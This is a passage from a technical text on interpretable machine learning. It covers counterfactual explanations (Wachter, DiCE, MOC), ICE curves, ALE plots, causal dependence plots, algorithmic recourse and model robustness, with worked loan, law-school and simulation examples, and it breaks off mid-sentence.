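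With a plain squared distance, the search gave race impossible values. Race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the five counterfactuals set it to 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. The optimiser treated race as a continuous number, and the model gave lower scores as that number rose. The first two students had above-average scores, so the search raised their race values to bring the scores down. The other three had below-average scores, so the search moved their race values below 0 to bring the scores up. Restricting the values to between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative numbers but not the fractions.

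Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. This is easy for one feature with two values, but ten such features would take 1,024 runs.

The table gives each student's GPA, LSAT score and race, followed by the counterfactuals found with race clamped. "Scaled" means the formula divides each squared change by a measure of the feature's spread.

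| Student and predicted score | Actual values | Squared distance | Scaled squared distance | L1 distance with MAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (0.17) | 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.0, 34.0, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 2 (0.54) | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| 3 (−0.77) | 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
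| 4 (−0.83) | 2.4, 28.5, black | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5 (−0.57) | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

Counterfactuals found with the plain squared distance mostly change GPA, giving one student a GPA of 8.4 and another −1.6. Under this distance, a one-point change in GPA counts the same as a one-point change in LSAT score, although GPAs cover a much narrower range. Scaling corrects this, and counterfactuals found with the L1 distance leave GPA unchanged.

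The final explanations use the last column. Student 1 would have had an average predicted score with an LSAT score of 34.0, student 2 with 32.4 and student 5 with 34.9. Student 3 would have had an average predicted score if they had been white and had an LSAT score of 33.5, and student 4 if they had been white and had an LSAT score of 35.8. Students 1 and 2 were already above average, so their explanations describe how they could have done worse.

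The statements for students 3 and 4 show that the model's output depends on race. They don't include the LSAT score either student would need as a black applicant, which an ICE curve for the LSAT score would show. The statements for the white students don't mention race, although they come from the same model. Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding from this that race is irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the features a decision depends on.

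They repeated the exercise with a model that predicts the risk of diabetes from eight features, this time keeping every feature within the range seen in the training data. Most explanations changed only one or two features. For example, one woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test had been 154.3.

### What makes a counterfactual good

Closeness is only one of the qualities that researchers look for. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package of that name, give measures for the most common ones:

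- Validity: the model's output for the changed input lies in the wanted range. If it does not, the measure is how far the output falls short.
- Proximity: the changed input is close to the original. They use the Gower distance, which divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts any change of category as 1 and averages over all features.
- Sparsity: the counterfactual changes few features.
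- Plausibility: the changed input resembles real cases, measured by its distance to the nearest ones in the data.
- Actionability: the person could make the change, so it leaves features such as country of birth alone.

Diversity measures how much the counterfactuals in a set differ from each other, for example by the average distance between pairs.

These criteria can rank the same candidates in different orders. The table below shows four candidates for the applicant with 40,000 euros and three missed payments. It uses the L1 distance, counting 10,000 euros or one missed payment as one unit. In this example, the two most similar real applicants who got a loan are one with 50,000 euros and one missed payment, and another with 55,000 euros and two missed payments.

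| Candidate | Score | Distance from the applicant | Features changed | Distance to the nearest real applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 70,000 euros, three missed payments | 5 (approve) | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B: 40,000 euros, one missed payment | 5 (approve) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 55,000 euros, two missed payments | 5 (approve) | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| D: 40,000 euros, two missed payments | 2 (refuse) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

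D is closest to the applicant, but it isn't valid. Among the valid candidates, B is the closest and C is the most plausible. If nobody can erase a missed payment from the record, A is the only one the applicant could act on, even though it is the furthest and least plausible. The most diverse pair of valid candidates is A and B, which leaves out C.

Conflicts like these are common. Dandl and colleagues note that sparse counterfactuals tend to be close to the original input, but inputs close to the original tend to get similar outputs, which makes validity harder to achieve. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that new methods generally beat older ones on the criteria their designers chose to optimise. Beyond validity, there is no agreed standard for deciding which method is best.

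### DiCE and sets of diverse counterfactuals

A single counterfactual may suggest something the person can't do, so several different ones are more likely to include a useful option. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a method called DiCE on this idea. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ at once by minimising

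average loss of the cᵢ + λ₁ × average distance of the cᵢ from x − λ₂ × diversity.

The loss replaces the squared gap used by Wachter and colleagues. It falls as the model's confidence in the desired decision rises, reaches zero at a fixed margin beyond the threshold, and stays at zero past that point. Pushing the output all the way to 0 or 1 would therefore require larger changes to the input without reducing the loss further.

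The diversity term is the determinant of a table of similarities, in which the entry for two counterfactuals a distance d apart is 1/(1 + d). For a set of two, it works out as

diversity = 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

The diversity of two counterfactuals rises quickly as they move apart, but soon levels off. It is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and 0.97 at a distance of 5.

The weights determine which set DiCE chooses. Mothilal and colleagues use λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. If DiCE had to choose two of the valid candidates A, B and C, with the distances in the table above, the loss term wouldn't affect the choice because all three have the same score. B and C have an average distance of 2.25 from the applicant and a diversity of 0.92, so their total is 0.5 × 2.25 − 0.92 = 0.21. The total is 0.28 for A and B, and 0.46 for A and C. DiCE chooses the set with the smallest total, so it would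 show the applicant B and C, neither of which is actionable. With λ₂ = 3, it would choose A and B instead.

DiCE starts from random inputs and follows the gradient for up to 5,000 steps. It then tries to change fewer features by returning numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the decision stays the same. Users can specify which features may change and within what range, for example that income can't rise above 200,000. In the loan example, ruling out changes to missed payments would leave only counterfactuals with higher incomes.

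The DiCE software also has a random-search version that needs only query access. It changes randomly chosen features to random permitted values, runs the model on the results and keeps those that receive the desired decision. This works for decision trees and other models without useful gradients. But the search doesn't minimise the formula above, so it may miss closer counterfactuals, and a different random seed can produce a different set.

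Mothilal and colleagues tested the gradient version of DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and bail, using 500 cases from each. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid, even when they asked for ten at a time. For comparison, they ran a search without a diversity term from ten random starting points, and on the bail data most of its results were invalid or duplicates. On one of the loan datasets, the numerical features of DiCE's counterfactuals differed from each other up to eleven times as much as those of the simpler methods, but the counterfactuals were also further from the original cases.

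Some of the explanations were informative but not useful as advice. According to one, a defendant would have been granted bail if he or she had been Caucasian, which raises the question of racial bias in the model. In the income data, getting married was one of the changes that led to a prediction of higher income, probably because married people in the dataset earned more.

### Keeping the criteria separate

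DiCE combines its criteria into one number, so someone has to set the weights before seeing any results. Dandl, Molnar and two co-authors proposed an alternative in 2020, multi-objective counterfactuals (MOC), in a paper reprinted in Molnar's doctoral thesis, *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). MOC scores each candidate separately on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. MOC returns every candidate that no other dominates (the Pareto set), and the user chooses among them.

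The search imitates evolution:

1. Create a population of candidates by changing some features of the original case.
2. Score all candidates on the four criteria and prefer those that few others dominate. Among similar scores, prefer candidates that differ from the rest.
3. Combine the feature values of the survivors, change some at random and set a few back to their original values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the results stop improving.

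MOC can use ICE curves to decide how often to change each feature in its starting candidates. For each feature, it computes the standard deviation along the case's ICE curve, the same quantity that Palar and colleagues average over all cases to rank features. By default, the feature with the largest standard deviation is changed in about 99% of the starting candidates and the one with the smallest in about 1%, with the others in between. In tests on ten datasets, this produced a better starting population.

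Under this rule, loan candidate D stays in the Pareto set even though the bank would refuse it, because no other candidate is as close to the applicant. A drops out because B is closer, more plausible, equally sparse and also valid, although A was the only one of the four candidates the applicant could act on. Actionability isn't one of the four scores, so MOC users have to specify in advance that missed payments can't change.

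The paper's example uses German credit data. A 22-year-old woman wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months, and a model gave her a 41% probability of being a good credit risk. The target was at least 50%. MOC returned 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 reached the target. All of these changed the duration of the loan, and 86% also changed the amount, because the probability rose for shorter and smaller loans, as the plot of the model's output over both features showed.

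In a benchmark on ten datasets, MOC dominated every valid counterfactual from DiCE, meaning that at least one MOC counterfactual was better on the four criteria taken together. This comparison favours MOC, because MOC optimises exactly these criteria, while DiCE has no term for plausibility. Against Recourse, a method that the benchmark applied to linear models, MOC dominated only 31% of the counterfactuals on one dataset and 45% on another, because Recourse's counterfactuals often stayed closer to the original case.

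### Which guarantees can go together

The conflicts in the loan table are matters of degree, and a different model or dataset might not have them. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that some stricter requirements can't all hold for every model and case. Their nine axioms concern what an explanation contains and how much it guarantees, and don't cover distance or plausibility.

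Counterfactual explanations can take two forms. A sufficient reason consists of new values that would change the decision, as in "if your income had been 70,000 euros". A necessary reason consists of existing values for which any replacement would change the decision.

One example is a system that suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. It recommends the beach whenever it is hot. It recommends the mountains to climbers in mild weather and to skiers in freezing weather, and otherwise suggests the cinema. For a climber on a hot day, the heat is a necessary reason for the beach, since any other temperature leads to a different suggestion. For a reader on a freezing day, there is no necessary reason for the cinema. If the weather turned mild, or if the friend preferred climbing, the suggestion would still be the cinema. Even changing both might not change the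 suggestion, because a skier in mild weather also goes to the cinema.

This case illustrates one of the seven incompatible combinations of axioms. No method can at once return an explanation for every case, use only values from the original case, and guarantee that any replacement of those values changes the decision. All seven combinations require an explanation for every case. Without that requirement, a method could satisfy the other axioms by never returning an explanation.

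A similar conflict affects sufficient reasons. An income of 70,000 euros is enough for the applicant with three missed payments, but not for someone with four. If four is the highest number on record, an income of 85,000 euros guarantees approval however many payments were missed. If an explanation may contain only new values, this stronger kind of guarantee doesn't exist for every model and case. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those that minimise a distance, give only the weaker kind, which holds only if everything else stays the same. These methods can always find an explanation unless users rule out changes to some features.

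Their axioms yield five types of counterfactual, three of which they say are new. They suggest that necessary reasons, when any exist, suit people better because such reasons are shorter and don't list every alternative value. They base this on earlier findings that people like concise explanations, not on an experiment with the five types.

### One case, many valid answers

The decision boundary in the loan example is a line, and every point on it or on its approving side is a valid counterfactual. With more features, there are more directions in which the input can change. Methods can therefore return different true explanations for the same applicant, depending on how they define a small change and sometimes on chance. For the applicant with three missed payments, a search with the L1 distance returns candidate B. WhatIf, one of the methods in the software of Dandl and colleagues, returns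 candidate C, the nearest real case with the wanted decision. If only income may change, the answer is candidate A.

Researchers call this the disagreement problem. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that it occurs between methods and within a single one. Among the law students, Student 5 needed an LSAT score of 20.6 and a GPA of 8.4 under one distance measure, but an LSAT score of 34.9 with an unchanged GPA under another. According to Stefanowski, even very similar methods produce counterfactuals that differ significantly in the features they change.

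The number of counterfactuals is a poor guide to how much they disagree. Dandl and colleagues ran MOC on a 30-year-old applicant whose predicted probability of being a good credit risk was 38.2%, and asked for at least 60%. It returned 82 counterfactuals, of which 40 were valid. All 40 lowered the credit amount. The first three changed nothing else and reduced it from 12,680 to 7,460, 7,054 and 6,435. These three give essentially the same advice, and the agreement among all 40 is useful because it suggests that the credit amount matters most for this applicant.

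Disagreement is more serious when the explanations point to different features, as candidates A and B do. The applicant would conclude from one that income was the problem and from the other that missed payments were. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, accept that having several explanations helps in some contexts, but they warn in their subtitle that transparency can be misleading. A company that sees all the valid explanations can choose which one to disclose.

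Stefanowski and two co-authors proposed pooling the counterfactuals from several methods. They keep those that no other dominates, then select the one closest to an ideal point, an imaginary counterfactual with the best value on every criterion. In their experiments, the selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single methods. Pooling makes the choice less dependent on any one method, but it still depends on the criteria and the distance measure used.

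### Whether counterfactuals help people predict a model

None of the criteria above measures whether reading a counterfactual helps someone understand the model. Mothilal and colleagues approximated this with a simulated user. They gave it the original case and up to ten counterfactuals, and it predicted the model's decision for each new input by copying the decision of the nearest of these examples. They tested it on 1,000 random inputs at each of three ranges around every case. Its accuracy was comparable to that of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to 5,000 samples around a case.

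The loan example shows why a varied set helps such a user. Suppose the user has seen only the refused application and candidate B, which has one missed payment. Asked about an applicant with 75,000 euros and three missed payments, the user would predict a refusal, because the refused application is nearer than B. But the bank's formula gives this applicant a score of 6, which means approval. If the user had also seen candidate A, with 70,000 euros and three missed payments, they would have correctly predicted the approval. Real people may not reason like this, and Mothilal and colleagues present the simulation as a step towards experiments with people.

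*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports one such experiment, in which people working on an abstract task learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. The result casts some doubt on methods that give up some proximity for plausibility. This may be because the closest counterfactual shows where the decision switches, while a more plausible one may lie well beyond that point. In an abstract task, people also have little background knowledge that an implausible example could contradict, so the result may not apply to loans or medicine.

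Experiments of this kind are rare in research on explaining AI systems. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of the papers presented their explanations as meant for users, but most included no tests with users. Many studies test only whether people like an explanation. In one survey he describes, 148 people chose the best explanations of how a neural network recognised animals in photos. Their choices correlated with the body parts they had already considered important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. People may therefore prefer an explanation because it matches how they recognise an animal themselves, whether or not it helps them predict what the network will do.

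## Changed inputs that could not occur in reality

ICE curves and most counterfactual searches change some features of a case and leave the others alone, which can produce a case unlike any in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Varying pregnancy while keeping sex fixed can produce inputs that describe pregnant men. *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (König, 2023) gives the example of two thermometers at neighbouring places in Berlin, one reading 20 degrees and the other minus 20.

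A model also returns an output for inputs that could not occur in reality. Its training data contained no similar examples, so the output is an extrapolation that depends on how that type of model extends patterns beyond its data. The output still accurately shows what the model does, but there is no evidence that it is a good prediction. The problem grows with the number of features, because the training cases are spread more thinly over the possible combinations.

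### Curves over an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues built a small example in which one kind of case never occurs. They generated 1,000 cases from

Y = 10X₁² + 1[X₂ ≥ 0] + noise,

with both features between −1 and 1. In a third of the cases both features were negative, in a third only X₁ was positive, and in a third only X₂ was positive. No case had two positive values. They trained a random forest on these data and drew the ICE curves for X₁.

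All the training cases with a positive X₂ have a negative X₁, but their curves rise to the right of zero, roughly in proportion to X₁². Although this happens to agree with the formula, the forest could not have learned it from the data, because a formula in which Y dropped to zero whenever both features were positive would have produced the same training cases.

The curves rise because of how decision trees make predictions. A tree groups the training cases by splitting on one feature at a time, then predicts the average outcome of the group a new case falls into. Take a case with X₁ = 0.9 and X₂ = 0.5, for which the formula gives 8.1 + 1 = 9.1. A tree that splits only on X₁ groups it with training cases whose X₁ is near 0.9. Those all have a negative X₂, so the prediction is about 8.1. If a tree first splits at X₂ = 0, the only training cases with a positive X₂ have a negative X₁. The new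 case is then grouped with those whose X₁ is just below zero, and the prediction is about 1, however large X₁ becomes. The forest averages many trees, so its curve rises if enough of them split on X₁ first. Other types of model may extend the curves differently.

Goldstein and colleagues made the extrapolation visible by putting a dot on each curve at the case's own value of X₁, the only point on the curve that belongs to an actual case. They also coloured the curves by whether X₂ was negative. On the curves with a positive X₂, the dots stop at zero, so everything further right is extrapolation. Without the colours, this gap would be easy to miss, because the cases with a negative X₂ have dots across the whole range. With dozens of features, an analyst may not know which one to colour by.

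In the white-wine model, many of the falling curves for low-alcohol wines turned upwards at higher pH, where the plot had no dots. This upturn was an extrapolation, and Goldstein and colleagues think the neural network probably carried over the upward trend of the high-alcohol wines. In their random forest for diabetes risk, the curves that rose most with skin thickness belonged mainly to younger people, and this rise was also an extrapolation.

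### Correlated features

Extrapolation can happen even in regions that contain some data. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome equal to x₁ plus a little noise, and a second feature, x₂, that had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect on the outcome. They trained random forests on 200 cases each. The forests' predictions depended mostly on x₁ close to the data, as they should, but on both features further away.

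Suppose a case has x₁ = x₂ = 0.1 and we raise x₂ to 0.9. The expected outcome is still 0.1. But hardly any training cases lie near the new point, so some trees group it with cases where both features are low and others with cases where both are high. The average of their predictions lies in between, and the ICE curve for x₂ therefore rises, although x₂ is irrelevant to the outcome. The curve correctly describes the forest, which does respond to x₂ at these inputs, but it would mislead anyone using it to learn about the data.

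A linear model doesn't have this problem, because its ICE curves are straight lines with a slope equal to the feature's coefficient, however correlated the features are. In a second simulation, with ten features and a linear outcome, Hooker and Mentch found that neural networks' ICE curves differed greatly from the true relationship when two features had a correlation of 0.9. They averaged each curve over 50 simulations, so a single network's curves would be even less reliable.

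### Staying close to the data

The simplest remedy is to trim the curves. Hooker and Mentch draw a curve as a solid line only over the values that the feature can take given the case's other features. They knew this range because they had generated the data. Anyone using real data has to estimate it, which takes training data that outside auditors usually lack. If a case has many features, few others may resemble it, and trimming may leave only a short piece of curve, so an applicant could not learn how the model responds to incomes outside that range.

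Keeping each feature between its lowest and highest values in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did in their diabetes example, is easier but rules out fewer unrealistic inputs. In the empty-quadrant data, 0.9 and 0.5 are both ordinary values, so these limits would allow their combination even though it is missing from the data.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots as a replacement for PDPs. They avoid most extrapolation by changing each case only slightly:

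1. Cut the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, query the model with the feature set to the interval's upper edge and then to its lower edge, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, and shift the whole curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

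Let b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on be the edges of the intervals, nₖ the number of cases in interval k, and zᵢ, as before, everything else about case i. Then

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(bₖ, zᵢ) − f(bₖ₋₁, zᵢ)] − c.

The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing v, the second over the cases in interval k, and c is the shift.

Apley's main example is the function x₁ + x₂², with two features that are nearly equal in every case. A case with x₁ = 0.32 and x₂ = 0.3 lies in the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, and contributes

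(0.4 + 0.09) − (0.3 + 0.09) = 0.1.

The x₂ term cancels, so the ALE curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope 1, which is correct. Averaging the model's outputs for the actual cases near each value of x₁ would be simpler, but it mixes the effects of x₁ and x₂. This average rises by about 0.5 + (0.64 − 0.09) = 1.05 between x₁ = 0.3 and x₁ = 0.8, instead of 0.5, because x₂ rises along with x₁.

When Apley trained a decision tree on 200 such cases, the PDP for x₁ was much too high at low values because the tree overestimated the outcome for combinations of a low x₁ and a high x₂, which did not occur in the data. The ALE curve was close to the truth. With neural networks trained on 50 simulated datasets, the ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the PDPs were of little use. ALE also takes fewer queries. It needs two per case however many intervals there are, while a PDP with 50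 grid values needs 50 per case.

But an ALE plot has a single curve for the whole dataset, so it doesn't answer an applicant's question about their own case. Opposite effects can cancel out, as in a PDP. In the earlier simulation, where half the cases had a slope of −5 and half a slope of +5, the ALE curve would also be flat. Because each small step in the curve comes from different cases, its total rise may not match the change in the model's prediction for any one case moved across the whole range.

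Apley gives the example of the product x₁ · x₂, where the features have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Each case's ICE curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂, and the PDP is flat. Among cases near a given x₁, the average slope is ρx₁. Adding up these slopes gives the parabola ρx₁²/2, minus a constant. Apley finds it unclear whether the flat PDP or the parabola is more meaningful, and advises against interpreting either without looking at the interaction.

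Conditional subgroups keep more detail. The analyst divides the data into groups within which the feature of interest is roughly independent of the others, then varies it only within each group. Splitting by sex avoids inputs that describe pregnant men, and splitting the empty-quadrant data at X₂ = 0 confines one group's curves to the left of zero. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends this approach because the results for each group fit both the model and the data. However, *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that the approach assumes the data can be divided this way. Two thermometers whose readings always nearly agree would need many narrow groups, and *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) warns that each group needs enough data for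 meaningful results.

Feature attributions involve the same choice. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for tree models, by default draw values for the missing features while ignoring their correlation with the known ones, and so query the model on unrealistic cases. Drawing values that fit the known features instead requires estimating how all the features depend on one another. This approach also mixes together the effects of correlated features, as in the average that rose by 1.05 instead of 0.5.

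The usual remedy for counterfactual explanations is to restrict the search to plausible inputs. Wachter and colleagues stress that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. They draw this lesson from adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice but that change a classifier's answer. Restricting the search can rule out the closest counterfactual, which best shows where the decision switches. It also requires data on real cases, and the result depends on how similar to those cases a counterfactual has to be.

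Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing a feature and retraining the model without it. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but it produces a different model. Retraining may help a scientist find out whether a feature carries useful information, but an auditor can't use it to learn how the bank's existing model uses that feature.

### When changing one feature changes others

Even a changed input that resembles real cases can be the wrong one for working out what would follow from a pay rise, because a change in one feature often causes changes in others. A structural causal model describes these links with one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term for everything left out. To find out what would have happened in a particular case, one first works out its noise terms from its actual values. One then sets the chosen variable to its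 new value, ignoring its usual equation, and recalculates all the variables that depend on it with the same noise. The equations are assumptions about the world, and data alone are rarely enough to determine them.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, combine such a model with ICE curves. At each grid value, the causal model first updates the features that depend on the plotted one, and only then does the predictive model receive the case. Their example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S, all in arbitrary units:

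F = 2P³ + noise,

S = F − P² + noise.

Higher parental income lowers the salary directly but raises it through better-funded schools. Suppose a predictive model has learned the second equation exactly, so it outputs F − P². Take a graduate with P = 1 and F = 2.1, whose funding noise term is therefore 0.1.

| Parental income | ICE curve (funding stays at 2.1) | Funding according to the causal model | Causal dependence curve |
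| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | −0.15 | 6.85 | 4.60 |

The two curves meet at the graduate's actual income, but the ICE curve falls and the causal dependence curve rises. Both curves are correct for the same model. The ICE curve shows what the model would output if income changed and school funding did not, while the causal dependence curve also includes the change in funding. PDPs differ from the average causal dependence curve in the same way.

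Loftus and colleagues prove that, in general, an ICE curve shows the direct effect of a feature on the model's output, with everything that the feature influences held at its actual value. ICE curves therefore have an exact causal meaning even when the causal links are unknown, but only for the model's output, not the real outcome. Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest on simulated data from their example. Its PDP for parental income rose slightly, although the true direct effect was negative. The forest may have had too few cases in which income and funding did not rise and fall together.

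Loftus and colleagues also saw the predicted trend reverse between plots in real data on proteins in human cells. They trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein from the levels of others, and used a published diagram of the causal links between them. As the level of the protein PKA rose, the prediction fell overall in the PDP, ALE and SHAP plots but rose in the causal dependence plot.

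An auditor can draw these curves with query access to the model and no more queries than an ICE plot needs. The auditor can also include a variable that the predictive model doesn't use, such as a protected characteristic that influences its inputs. But a wrong causal model gives misleading curves. If parental income had no effect on school funding, the causal dependence curve in the table would be the same as the ICE curve. When several causal models are credible, Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of curves they produce.

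### Counterfactuals as advice

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) applies the same reasoning to people who want a better decision. A counterfactual explanation describes the input a person would need, but not how to achieve it. The paper argues that recourse should recommend interventions, meaning actions whose effects on all the features have been worked out with a causal model.

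In one of their examples, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 reaches only 200,000. The counterfactuals that change one feature are a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But suppose that applicants save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + noise.

The applicant's noise term is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. At a salary of 85,000, the balance would rise to 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the total would be 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000. A raise of 10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the 25,000 in the counterfactual.

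This counterfactual calls for too large a change, but in other cases following one may achieve nothing. Suppose a team wants to raise the yield of its rice paddy by two units and can choose the location. A model's predicted yield rises by one unit per 100 metres of altitude and by one unit per degree of temperature, but temperature falls by one degree per 100 metres. The counterfactual that changes only altitude places the paddy 200 metres higher, where it would be two degrees colder and the predicted yield would be the same as before. The team could keep the temperature constant with a greenhouse, but the counterfactual leaves out this second action and its cost.

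Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the described input only if those features don't affect any other features. They also distinguish features a person can change directly from those that can change only as a result of something else. For example, a person can't directly raise their credit score, but it may rise when their savings do. Rules that only label features as fixed or changeable don't capture this distinction.

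They tested the approach on German credit data. A model had classed a 32-year-old man as a risky customer, and the counterfactual was that he be six years older. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less, which also shortened the loan from 24 months to 22. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, actions based on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the causal method's recommendations for one type of model and 65% more for another.

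These figures assume that the causal model is correct. Karimi and colleagues chose the links between the features and estimated the equations by linear regression, then used the same equations to find the actions and predict their results. If the equations are right, a search over interventions can never do worse than a counterfactual that works, so the comparison shows how large the gain could be, but not whether people would get it. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Karimi and co-authors later developed methods that need only partial causal knowledge. In tests on synthetic data, these gave more reliable recommendations than non-probabilistic methods. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026).

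Even advice based on a correct causal model may change the decision without changing the condition being predicted. König distinguishes between appearing healthy and being healthy. If a model diagnoses a disease partly from its symptoms, a drug that suppresses the symptoms changes the diagnosis but leaves the disease untreated.

Causal links matter less when people use counterfactual explanations to find errors in their own records, a use that Wachter and colleagues put forward in defence of their method. Suppose a bank's file lists two missed payments for an applicant, and the explanation is that one missed payment would have led to approval. If the applicant missed only one, the bank has to correct only that field. Salary and savings stay as they are, so it is right to change one feature and keep the rest fixed.

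Wachter and colleagues accept that an accurate causal model could help experts, such as doctors deciding how to move a patient out of a risk group, but claim that counterfactuals can be useful without one. This is convincing for understanding and contesting a decision. It is weaker for their third purpose, showing people what they could change to get a better result, because an action can also affect features other than the one it targets. They suggest combining a change of income with a change of career to make a counterfactual realistic, but choosing such combinations already relies on causal knowledge.

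### When an unrealistic input is a fair test

Whether an unrealistic input is a problem depends on what someone wants to know. König distinguishes changes to a model's inputs from changes in the world. Someone who wants to know whether a diagnostic model's formula uses the patient's sex can change only that field, even if the result is a pregnant man. But finding out what a patient could do to get a different diagnosis requires following the effects of each action, and an ICE curve that holds those effects fixed does not show this.

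Scientists who use a model to learn about the world also need realistic inputs, because the model's predictions have been tested against data only for such inputs. A PDP can estimate a real causal effect only under strict conditions. The model must be accurate at all the inputs used, and the other features must account for the common causes of the plotted feature and the outcome without including anything that the plotted feature affects.

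Unrealistic inputs are also a fair test when the model might actually receive them. Clerks mistype numbers, sensors fail, and features that used to move together can come apart. König illustrates this with a model whose output is

x₁ + c · x₂ − c · x₃,

where x₂ and x₃ are almost always nearly equal. The outcome depends only on x₁, and in ordinary data the other two terms cancel out, so a scientist studying the outcome can ignore them. But suppose that c is 5 and that x₂ and x₃ are readings from two sensors, both equal to 1. If the second sensor fails and reports 0, the output jumps by 5. An ICE curve for x₃ shows this at once, because it falls by 5 for each unit of x₃. A plot of the average output for real cases near each value of x₃ would be almost flat, and a counterfactual search restricted to plausible inputs would never try the combination that causes the jump.

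## What the two methods show about a model's robustness

A model is robust at a given case if small changes to the input leave its output the same. Robustness can also mean, for example, staying accurate on new kinds of data, but ICE curves and counterfactual explanations give information about the first, narrower property. Small changes are common in practice, since people round their income on forms and a payment that arrives a day late may count as missed.

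### Margins, jumps and reversals on an ICE curve

Suppose an applicant earns 60,000 euros and has missed two payments. The score is 12 − 6 = 6, so the bank approves the application. The income curve falls to the threshold of 5 at 55,000 euros, so the approval has a margin of 5,000 euros. It has no margin for missed payments, because a third would lower the score to 3.

A steeper curve leaves a smaller margin. If each 10,000 euros were worth 10 points rather than 2, and the applicant's score were still 6, the bank would refuse the loan after a drop in income of just over 1,000 euros. A jump is the extreme case, and the curves of models built from decision trees have many jumps. If the score jumps at 50,000 euros, two applicants whose incomes differ by one euro can get different decisions. A jump usually falls between two grid values, and an auditor can locate it by querying the midpoint of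 the interval, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the jump, and so on. Ten queries narrow an interval of 10,000 euros to less than 10 euros.

A curve may also run in the wrong direction. A lender would normally expect the score never to fall as income rises, if all else stays equal. Two queries for one applicant are enough to show that the model violates this expectation, if the score is lower at the higher income. Proving that the model always behaves as expected is much harder, because even if every plotted curve rises throughout, another applicant's curve may fall.

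### The nearest counterfactual as a radius

The distance from a case x to its nearest counterfactual is

r(x) = min d(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f is the model's decision. This number is also the case's local robustness radius, because every input closer to x than r(x) gets the same decision. A counterfactual explanation reports the point at which the decision switches, and a robustness test reports how far away it is.

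Like the counterfactual, the radius depends on the distance measure. If 10,000 euros or one missed payment counts as one unit, the radius for the applicant with 40,000 euros and three missed payments is 2 under the L1 distance. The ICE curves show this number, since they cross the threshold at a distance of 3 for income and 2 for missed payments. With a linear score and the L1 distance, the nearest crossing always lies on an ICE curve, because no combination of changes reaches the threshold in a shorter distance than changing the best single feature. Under the Euclidean distance, the nearest point has about 49,200 euros and 1.6 missed payments. It is 1.66 away, and neither ICE curve passes through it.

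### Small changes to many features

The gap between 2 and 1.66 is modest because the loan formula has only two features. Consider instead a linear classifier with d features, all with a weight of 1, and a case whose score is m above the threshold. If only one feature changes, it has to move by m. If all of them move together, each has to move by only m/d, and the Euclidean length of the joint change is

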